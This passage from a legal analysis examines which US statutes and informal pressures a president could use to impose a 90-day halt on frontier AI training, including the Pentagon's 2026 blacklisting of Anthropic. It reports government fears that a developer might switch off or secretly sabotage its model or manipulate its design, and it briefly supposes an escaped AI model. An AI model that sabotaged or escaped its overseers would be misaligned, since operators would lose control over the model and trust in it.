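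An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend because the result would look like a new product. Some agencies believe they can compel companies to make things those companies do not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees because he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item.

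A halt avoids this dispute because it does not require a company to make anything. Government lawyers could also reuse the argument about "conditions" and say that if the president may allocate computing services on condition that the Pentagon can use them freely, he may also allocate them on condition that nobody uses them for a run above 10^26 operations. The comparison is imperfect because Hegseth wanted a service for the armed forces, which is what the Act was written to provide, while a halt would withhold a service from everybody.

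The threat also showed how much pressure the government can apply without a court ruling. A company that wants to fight a DPA order risks prosecution if it disobeys first. Rozenshtein expects that it would comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. For a 90-day halt, even a few days of compliance would be useful to the government, though the government could still lose the case.

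### An industry pause under section 708

The DPA offers a gentler way to stop training if the leading developers are willing. Companies that compete with each other normally cannot agree to limit their output, because antitrust law treats this as a serious offence. Section 708 gives them a defence if they make the agreement under government supervision. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" and consults the companies.
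2. Federal officials run the meetings under published rules and keep a full record. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission monitor them.
3. The official sponsoring the agreement certifies that it is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. Companies that follow the approved terms can use the agreement as a defence in federal or state antitrust cases. During an emergency it can also protect them from claims that they broke a contract.

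On 11 June 2026, Trump made a finding in the words required by section 708 in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came the next day.

AI developers could agree not to start training runs above 10^26 operations for 90 days and to let officials check their records. They might accept this if they feared a dangerous model but did not want to stop while their rivals continued. The agreement would still have to help provide for the national defence, which would again raise the question of whether the Act can be used to restrict production. Congress included the expansion of "production capacity and supply" in the section's heading. But fewer people would have a reason to challenge the agreement if the leading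 companies consented to it.

A voluntary agreement under section 708 would be slow to arrange. Trump delegated the section 708 power for COVID-19 on 27 March 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August, nearly five months later, which is longer than the halt itself would last. Government lawyers could prepare an agreement in advance, even if Title I lapsed, because section 708 does not expire with it. But they could not make a company sign, and one well-funded developer that stayed out could ruin the arrangement for the others.

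### The sample order under Title I

Title I best supports the instruction that cloud providers refuse training runs above 10^26 operations. Renting out computing time fits the definition of a service, and providers already have the contracts and usage records they need to carry it out. Section 707 protects them from damages claims for complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The instruction could cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

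The ban on developers training with their own chips is a little harder to support, because they are not supplying anything to anyone. The government would have to say that it was allocating the use of their facilities, as the War Production Board did with the gold mines. That is a fair reading of "facilities", and it would be odd if Google could escape the order just because it owned the data centre. As with rented chips, the government would need a credible defence purpose for taking the computing time away from training.

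The release ban has the weakest support. A finished model is not scarce in the ordinary sense, because the owner can copy the file almost for free. If a court treated the model as a material, keeping it off the market would look like controlling its general distribution, and the president would have to make the findings in subsection (b). Officials might instead restrict the chips used to run the new model for customers. That could delay a chatbot with millions of users, but it would not stop a developer from posting the weights online, which takes little computing power.

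For a domestic halt, the DPA is clearly better than export controls or IEEPA because it also applies to companies without foreign ties. Even so, a court would probably reject an order whose only purpose was to stop AI from advancing. A narrower order would have a much better chance if it moved computing time to urgent defence work, let other training continue and ended when that work was finished. However, such an order might not stop every training run above the threshold.

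Anyone who wilfully breaks a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise a company's maximum fine to $200,000, or to twice what it gained from the offence. Most of these fines would be trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, though the risk of prison would matter to executives. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction under section 706, and a developer that kept training despite the injunction could be held in contempt. An early injunction would be far more useful for enforcing a 90-day halt than a fine imposed a year later.

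## Powers over communications, electricity, permits and secret research

A president who could not rely on the Defense Production Act might try to stop AI companies indirectly, by closing their network connections, cutting off their electricity, suspending their permits or declaring their work secret. Congress has passed laws on all four subjects, and most apply to wholly American companies. But it wrote each law for a narrow purpose, and they cover less of AI development than some commentators suggest.

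### Radio stations and emitting devices

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) sets out the president's war powers over communications. Commentators often conflate its two main clauses. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, lists control of both wire and radio among the powers a president gains in "wartime" or a "national emergency". A national emergency is enough for subsection (c), which covers radio, but subsection (d), which covers wires, requires a state or threat of war.

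Under subsection (c), printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president may close "any station for radio communication". The president may also close a device if it meets two tests:

- It can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles, or 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz in modern units.
- It is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

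Bullock and colleagues suggest that this clause could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centres used for AI, although they doubt that a president would try it and are unsure whether courts would agree. The radiation test is easy to meet, because a chip running at 2 gigahertz leaks faint radio noise within the range. But nobody could navigate by that noise from five miles away. Their reading works only if a server counts as a navigational aid because its software can give directions, in which case the radiation plays no part in the navigation. The clause more naturally covers beacons and other transmitters whose signals guide a traveller.

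The history of the clause supports the narrower reading. Congress added the wording about devices in October 1951 to cover radio facilities that might help an enemy navigate, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. In *Executive Order 10312* that December, Truman (1951) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to plan how to silence stations so that hostile aircraft and missiles could not navigate by them. He gave the commission no authority over what the stations broadcast.

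Bullock and colleagues also note that some data centres may fall outside the clause because they send data through optical fibre. The light in those cables has a frequency of nearly 200,000 gigahertz, about 2,000 times the statutory maximum. Subsection (c) would let a president shut down a data centre's satellite dish or microwave link, but is a very poor basis for switching off its servers.

### Wire facilities in war or threat of war

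Subsection (d) is more useful because it lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. The Act defines wire communication to include signals sent by "wire, cable, or other like connection", which should cover fibre. In Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler reads the clause as covering telephone and internet networks. The Obama administration seems to have taken a similar view, since Lawfare reports that a Homeland Security official cited section 706 to Congress in 2010 as an existing emergency power.

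Laura West disagrees, arguing in a Georgetown national security law publication that current law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers or parts of the internet during a massive cyberattack. She has a good point about computers, because the chips in a data centre mostly calculate, even though the router that connects them to the internet is plainly a wire facility. Government lawyers could answer that a training cluster is thousands of chips exchanging signals by cable. If a court accepted that, almost any office with networked computers would be a wire facility too, so judges would probably want clearer wording from Congress.

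Closing only the outside connections would enforce the sample order unevenly. A developer could load its training data in advance and finish a run inside one building with no internet connection, but a run spread across several sites would stop. Remote use of a new model would also stop, but so would remote use of older models on the same servers, which the sample order allows. The clause lets the president close a facility but contains no obvious power to regulate what people compute there. Subsection (g) also forbids the president to change the FCC's rules in ways the commission itself could not, so changing those rules would not get around this limit.

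A further obstacle is that the president can use these powers only in a state or threat of war. The Act does not define a threat of war, and judges would be reluctant to contradict a president who said that, for example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan was one. An escaped American AI model would not count as a threat of war, however dangerous it was. The powers end six months after the war or threat does. The Act also lets Congress end them earlier by concurrent resolution, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against legislative vetoes makes the validity of that provision doubtful.

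A separate clause, subsection (a), lets the president give essential communications priority with telephone companies and other carriers, but only while the country is at war. In *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, Reissman reports that Matthew Conaty, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that a president could abuse this power. A president could use it to move military messages ahead of a developer's data, but not to forbid training.

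### How Roosevelt used section 706

Franklin Roosevelt used subsection (c) in the Second World War, although Bullock and colleagues write that it has never been used. On 10 December 1941 he issued rules for using, controlling and closing radio stations, in an order catalogued as the President of the United States' *Radio stations* (1941). He gave the powers to the Defense Communications Board, a committee of communications and military officials. The FCC had already closed amateur radio on 8 December, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, by its own order, which QST's *War Comes* (1942) reprinted.

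The president then had no similar power over wires. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended granting one because several thousand independent telephone companies ran their own lines and the armed forces might not have time to negotiate with them. The committee added that no agency planned to take over the industry the way Woodrow Wilson had in 1918 under a separate wartime resolution. Congress passed subsection (d) in January 1942.

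*Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942) then let the board choose particular wire facilities, or types of facility, for government use or closure, but only where this was essential to national security and the conduct of the war. Owners were to carry on business as usual unless the board decided otherwise. These orders are decent precedents for closing selected facilities in a declared war, but much weaker ones for forbidding one kind of computation across a whole industry in peacetime.

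The Act requires the government to pay owners "just compensation" only for "use or control" of their property. If the government closes a facility without using or controlling it, the owner gets nothing under the Act and would have to argue that the Constitution requires payment. If the government uses a facility, the president sets the amount. An owner who thinks it is too low receives 75% of that amount and can sue for the rest.

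The Act's penalties for wilful disobedience are small. A company faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. But someone who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country can receive up to 20 years in prison.

### Cutting a data centre's electricity

AI training needs so much electricity that a president might try to stop it by cutting off its power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency authority over the grid. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as discretion to temporarily require "almost any change" to how the electricity system operates.

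The Secretary must first find an emergency caused by "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of power or equipment, or other causes. The Secretary may then require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. All four nouns describe supplying or moving power. The section does not mention cutting off a customer, but an order to deliver scarce power to hospitals could leave less for a data centre.

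Energy Secretary Chris Wright applied section 202(c) to data centres several times in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records an order of 24 January that let the Texas grid operator make them run their backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) did the same on 18 May for PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C. PJM expected less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves that day because of unusual heat.

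Wright let PJM use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during the stage of an emergency that would require blackouts. The order lasted three days and exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres and similar facilities. It moved data centres from the grid to backup power, but a training run could continue as long as the site had enough generators and fuel. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists similar orders for PJM and other grid operators through October, most lasting about a week or less.

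A real electricity shortage could justify a harsher order, but probably not one that followed the sample order's limit of 10^26 operations. At roughly one megawatt for every 1,000 H100-equivalents, a training run on 100,000 of them draws about 100 megawatts, whether the model's total is just below that limit or just above it. An official trying to save electricity would have no reason to treat the two runs differently, or to keep either one off for 90 days once the weather improved.

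Courts have also started to scrutinize what counts as an emergency. The Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep its Campbell coal plant open past its planned closure on 31 May 2025, even though regulators had approved the utility's plan to replace the power. On 11 September 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026).

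The department issued another Campbell order on 13 November, to last until 12 February 2027. In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the September ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). If judges will not let the department use section 202(c) to keep a power plant open without a sufficient emergency, they are unlikely to let it use the section to stop computation while power is plentiful. But the case took more than fifteen months from the plant's planned closing date. A ruling would have to come much faster to help a developer during a 90-day halt.

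Section 215A of the same Act fits an AI emergency better. If the president identifies a "grid security emergency", such as an imminent cyberattack on the power system, the Secretary can order whatever emergency measures are needed to protect the grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it. This power might support disconnecting a data centre that was running the attack, but not an industry-wide halt.

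### The offshore wind stop-work orders

The Trump administration has already tried to halt an industry's projects for 90 days on national security grounds. On 22 December 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, an Interior Department agency, suspended work on five wind farms off Virginia, New York, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. The bureau relied on 30 C.F.R. 585.417, an Interior regulation on suspending offshore energy leases, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026).

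The orders cited new classified Pentagon information about "the rapid evolution of relevant adversary technologies", as quoted in Mondaq's *White House Efforts to Kill the Offshore Wind Industry Fare Poorly*. According to the orders, only a suspension could feasibly prevent the harm. The main stated concern was turbine interference with radar. Supporters of the projects replied that the Defense Department had reviewed and approved the wind farms during the original permitting.

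All five developers sued and won preliminary injunctions, which let them resume building while their cases continued. Judge Royce Lamberth ruled first, on 12 January 2026, for Revolution Wind, which was about 87% complete, according to Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects*. Judge Brian Murphy found that the government had failed to "adequately explain or justify the decision to halt construction" of Vineyard Wind, according to Electrek. The last injunction came on 2 February, so the suspensions lasted between 21 and 42 of their planned 90 days.

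Troutman's *Five for Five* (2026) notes that the orders were short and nearly identical, and that four judges in three jurisdictions issued the injunctions. According to *Courts Blow Back the Trump Administration’s Offshore Wind Freeze*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the orders, the judges were allowed to read the classified report and still did not think it justified stopping construction. A president halting AI should expect judges to ask for the secret evidence too, and for reasons specific to each company.

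An AI halt would not necessarily fail the same way. The wind developers had nearly finished structures and tight construction schedules, so they could more easily show that delay would cause irreparable harm. An AI developer could often save its progress and resume training later, though it would argue that it could not recover 90 lost days in a fast-moving market. The wind rulings were also preliminary, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in February that the government would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration to Appeal Offshore Wind Farm Rulings* (2026).

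The wind developers were also building on seabed leased from the government, which gave it an advantage it lacks over most AI companies. Companies need no federal permit to train a model, and most data centres stand on private land. Some data centres need federal permits for construction, for example to fill wetlands. Officials could delay those permits, but this would hold up future sites and leave existing ones running. The government has more power over a data centre on federal land, though how much depends on the lease.

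Delay can still do a lot of damage to projects that need permits. In August 2026 a judge in Oregon ordered the Pentagon to complete reviews of onshore wind projects, which industry groups said it had been holding up across the country for the past year (Tamborrino (2026), in *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*). Four days later, another court let Interior reconsider construction permits it had already given to the Atlantic Shores wind project (Zhang (2026), in *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). A president who wanted to slow the growth of computing power over several years could use similar tactics against new data centres, but they would be far too slow for the sample order.

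### Nuclear secrets and patent applications

Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot simply classify a private company's AI research. Two statutes also restrict information that private parties develop themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private physicist works it out alone. It stays classified until the government removes it from the category. The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

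If a model could produce a workable bomb design, the government could argue that the design is Restricted Data, and perhaps that the weights contain it. That would be a serious argument against publishing those weights. The argument would be much weaker if applied to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the definition depends on nuclear content, not on a model's size or general ability. A developer could also remove sensitive material from the training data or block dangerous answers. Bullock and colleagues think the government is somewhat unlikely to use the Atomic Energy Act to oversee AI unless Congress passes new legislation.

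The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an application or granting a patent would be "detrimental to the national security", the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation for damage caused by the order.

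Officials have applied this law to computer science. In 1978 they put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and lifted it the same year after protests. A similar order could cover a new training method described in a patent application. But a developer can avoid an order by keeping the method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, as AI companies often do. Secrecy orders are also poorly suited to stopping a company from using its own method in private, because they restrict what an inventor may reveal.

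Neither statute covers AI research in general. Congress made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it is created, but it has not done the same for algorithms. Even if it did, a company could keep its discovery secret and still train a larger model. Secrecy orders would also raise free speech objections. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead legally prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, but a president would need new legislation to impose that prohibition on American researchers.

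### How much of the sample order each power could enforce

Section 706(d) could give the President the most enforcement power, but only in war or under threat of war, and using it would disrupt much more than the sample order is meant to. The other powers could affect only particular sites, connections or models.

| Power | Training above 10^26 operations | Release of new models | Cloud providers' refusal of such work |
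|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706(c) | Almost nothing | Access through radio or satellite links | Almost nothing |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | Runs that depend on outside connections | Remote access, along with access to older models | Could close a provider's connections, but not choose which work it accepts |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Brief interruptions during a real power shortage | Brief interruptions | Nothing directly |
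| Federal permits and leases | Future sites, and perhaps sites on federal land | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Atomic Energy Act | Almost nothing | Models that reveal nuclear weapons data | Nothing |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Nothing | Details of inventions in patent applications | Nothing |

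## Halting AI through contracts, requests and pressure

A president can also ask AI companies to stop, which requires no statute if they agree, and can make it expensive for them to refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI did. The administration also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Officials have used this pressure on contracts and on the release of finished models, but there is no public sign that they have used it to stop a training run.

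### When a request becomes coercion

In April 1962, U.S. Steel and several rivals raised their prices. President John F. Kennedy had no power to forbid the increases, but he attacked the companies at a press conference, the Justice Department began an antitrust investigation, and the Pentagon steered orders to mills that had kept their old prices. U.S. Steel withdrew its increase within three days, partly because those mills would otherwise have taken its customers. Competition would work against a president seeking an AI halt, because a developer that kept training while its rivals paused would pull ahead.

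The Supreme Court limited official pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors, naming titles it considered unsuitable for young readers. The commission had no power to ban books, but in its letters it thanked distributors for their "cooperation" and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would later visit to ask what they had done. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and the Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

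*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) involved pressure on a group's business partners. According to the NRA, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its views. Courts look mainly at four things to tell persuasion from coercion:

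- the wording and tone of the message
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing

A polite request that OpenAI delay a model would seem acceptable on the first and last points. The other two are harder for the government, because the Commerce Department can restrict a model's exports and every developer saw it do this to Anthropic in June. A developer that wins such a case may still not get compensation. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

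*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, but courts have not settled how far AI training counts as speech. A developer that only wanted to finish a training run might therefore have to rely on other law, such as 5 U.S.C. 558(b), which forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no law authorises. That provision would help a company that officials had punished for refusing, but it would not help much if the company had simply agreed, because a judge would have no sanction to strike down.

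Customers who lost access to a model would also struggle to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing. The users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm.

### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon asked that autumn to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic gave up all its usage restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

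Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic was due to expire at 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump instructed every federal agency in a post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

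Neither man cited a legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's note to contractors. Agencies obeyed anyway, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day.

Two letters dated 3 March set out the legal basis. One cited 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement law, and the other 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on government-wide supply chain security. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains.

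### What the Pentagon could and could not exclude

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military computers. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence work, command of the armed forces or weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must:

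1. consult procurement officials
2. find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
3. tell the relevant committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work

The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary.

The secretary can then keep the supplier out of national security systems and out of technology that contractors provide for them. Section 3252 does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies' work or control sales between private parties. For example, a contractor could not build Claude into a missile control system, but it could use Claude for its own accounts. A hospital or bank with no military work could still buy Claude.

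Hegseth's post went much further. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and hold Pentagon contracts. Taken literally, the post would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which could have stopped much of Anthropic's training. It was the closest the government has come to the sample order's instruction to cloud providers, though it was aimed at one company. In court, government lawyers conceded that no statute supported it.

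Even so, the post scared customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The $200 million agreement was worth far less than that, so most of the pressure came through other companies, where the government had the least legal power.

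The designation did not stop Anthropic from developing AI. The company gave selected partners its Mythos model in April and released Fable 5 in June. It still had not accepted the Pentagon's contract term when the courts ruled in August and September.

### The rulings so far

Two courts have now judged much the same conduct and reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
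| 26 March | Federal district court in northern California | Blocked Trump's instruction, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Northern California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held all three measures unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

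The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In its four-page justification memo, the Pentagon cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The Pentagon wrote the memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

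The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but backed away from this after the company explained that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon still argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that the government's behaviour did not suggest that it really feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, days before the designation, implied that the military needed Claude. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

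Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using a product. Trump's instruction failed because of its motive and the lack of notice. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

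The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses it considered lawful and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found no violation of the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

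The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from Defense Department work, but it did not revive Hegseth's ban on private dealings. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

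*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

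Even if the September ruling stands, a president would find it hard to use against a company that refused to pause training. Katsas accepted a fear about how Claude would behave inside military systems. Officials would have to explain how a refusal to pause threatens the military's own computers, but a developer that keeps training a commercial model gives the Pentagon no new reason to expect sabotage.

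### The executive order of 2 June

The administration's formal policy on new models is milder. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified pre-release tests of advanced models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order's voluntary 30-day reviews apply only to those models.

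Because the order disclaims mandatory licensing, officials cannot cite the framework as authority to require a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it sent Anthropic its export letter.

OpenAI launched next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want the process to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The request had delayed the wider release by about twelve days.

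Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which partners got early access to their new models, but by mid-July the administration was choosing them, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

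### Is this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government now sets standards for leading models, chooses who sees them early and decides when the public can have them. No single step created a licence, but the export letter showed every developer what might happen if it refused. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour a company his family had invested in, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

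The Center is a liberal group that frequently criticises Trump, but others have made the same complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that generally favours light regulation, also describes an involuntary preapproval system. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) had warned in June that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

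The administration's first answer is that the order's text does not require anyone to take part. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and the broad launch was cleared in less than two weeks. The government could fairly add that it must know what a model can do to protect its own computers, and that developers have asked for its help with testing.

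The administration is right that this is not legally a licence, because a company that released a new model without asking would break no law unless Commerce had already sent it a letter or issued a rule. In practice, the difference is small for a developer with foreign users, because Commerce can send a letter the day the model is released. The critics more accurately describe how releases worked in the summer of 2026, although two companies are little evidence of how the system will treat others.

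The threat depends on the export power behind it, so if a court held that letting foreigners use a model over the internet is not an export, developers would have less reason to wait for permission. Neither the framework nor the GPT-5.6 request applied to training, so a company that cooperated fully could train its next model during the 30-day review.

### Conditions on contracts and grants

The government can also put its demands into contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A president could tell agencies to buy only from developers that stay below 10^26 operations for 90 days. The legal basis would probably be a 1949 procurement law that lets presidents set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency.

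Joe Biden relied on that law in 2021 to require federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three appeals courts ruled against him, largely because the rule had too little to do with buying goods and services efficiently. A fourth ruled for him, and Biden withdrew the mandate before the Supreme Court considered the question. A rule about the AI models a company trains for private customers would face the same objection. Agencies could refuse to buy newly trained large models with less legal risk, but that would only keep the models out of government offices.

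Grants offer even less leverage. An agency can generally forbid a university to spend its grant on a large training run, but hardly any university could afford one. The leading developers pay for training with investors' money and their own revenue.

### Asking for the sample order

A president could ask for all three parts of the sample order without citing any statute. Of the three, companies would be most likely to agree to delay new releases, because OpenAI has already done so and refusal could bring an export letter. But OpenAI waited only about 12 days, Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18, and the June order contemplates 30. A 90-day delay would be a much bigger sacrifice, and a company might agree to the first month and then start asking when it could launch.

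Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have reason to cooperate because they sell a lot of cloud computing to the government. SpaceXAI might too, since SpaceX depends on federal launch contracts. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so the threat of losing government business would matter less to it. Anthropic is hard to predict because it refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions but obeyed the export letter within hours.

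If a cloud provider such as Amazon cancelled a developer's training run at an official's informal request, the developer could sue it for breach of contract. The Defense Production Act and IEEPA protect companies that obey orders issued under them, but that protection would not cover a phone call from the White House. A provider would probably ask for a written order before turning away a large customer.

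The request to stop training would be the hardest to enforce. Officials would have no right to inspect data centres or read training logs, so they would have to rely on what each company told them. Developers would also want to know that their rivals had stopped, but they could safely agree to stop together only through the slow section 708 procedure. One or two might still pause if officials showed them convincing evidence of danger. A pause across the industry might last a few weeks, though there is no precedent to support that estimate.

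If Meta refused, the president could criticise the company and agencies could stop buying from it. They would have to avoid punishing it for anything it had said, and Lin's ruling suggests that angry posts would be used against them in court. The Commerce Department could threaten to restrict exports of the finished model. None of this would make it illegal for Meta to continue the training run, and the companies that had paused would soon question why they were still waiting. They might well resume training, or press the president to bind Meta with a formal order under the Defense Production Act.

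## Free speech, due process and compensation

If Meta refused to pause and the president formally ordered it to under a statute that clearly covers the halt, Meta could still challenge the order under the Constitution. The First Amendment limits restrictions on speech. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, and payment when it takes private property for public use. A short halt based on computing power would probably survive most of these challenges. Courts would be much more likely to strike down an order that restricted publication or singled out a company that had criticised the president.

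### How closely judges would examine a halt

A halt might restrict training, source code, model weights, a model's outputs or published research. For each, judges would ask whether the order restricts speech and, if so, whether it does so because of the speech's content.

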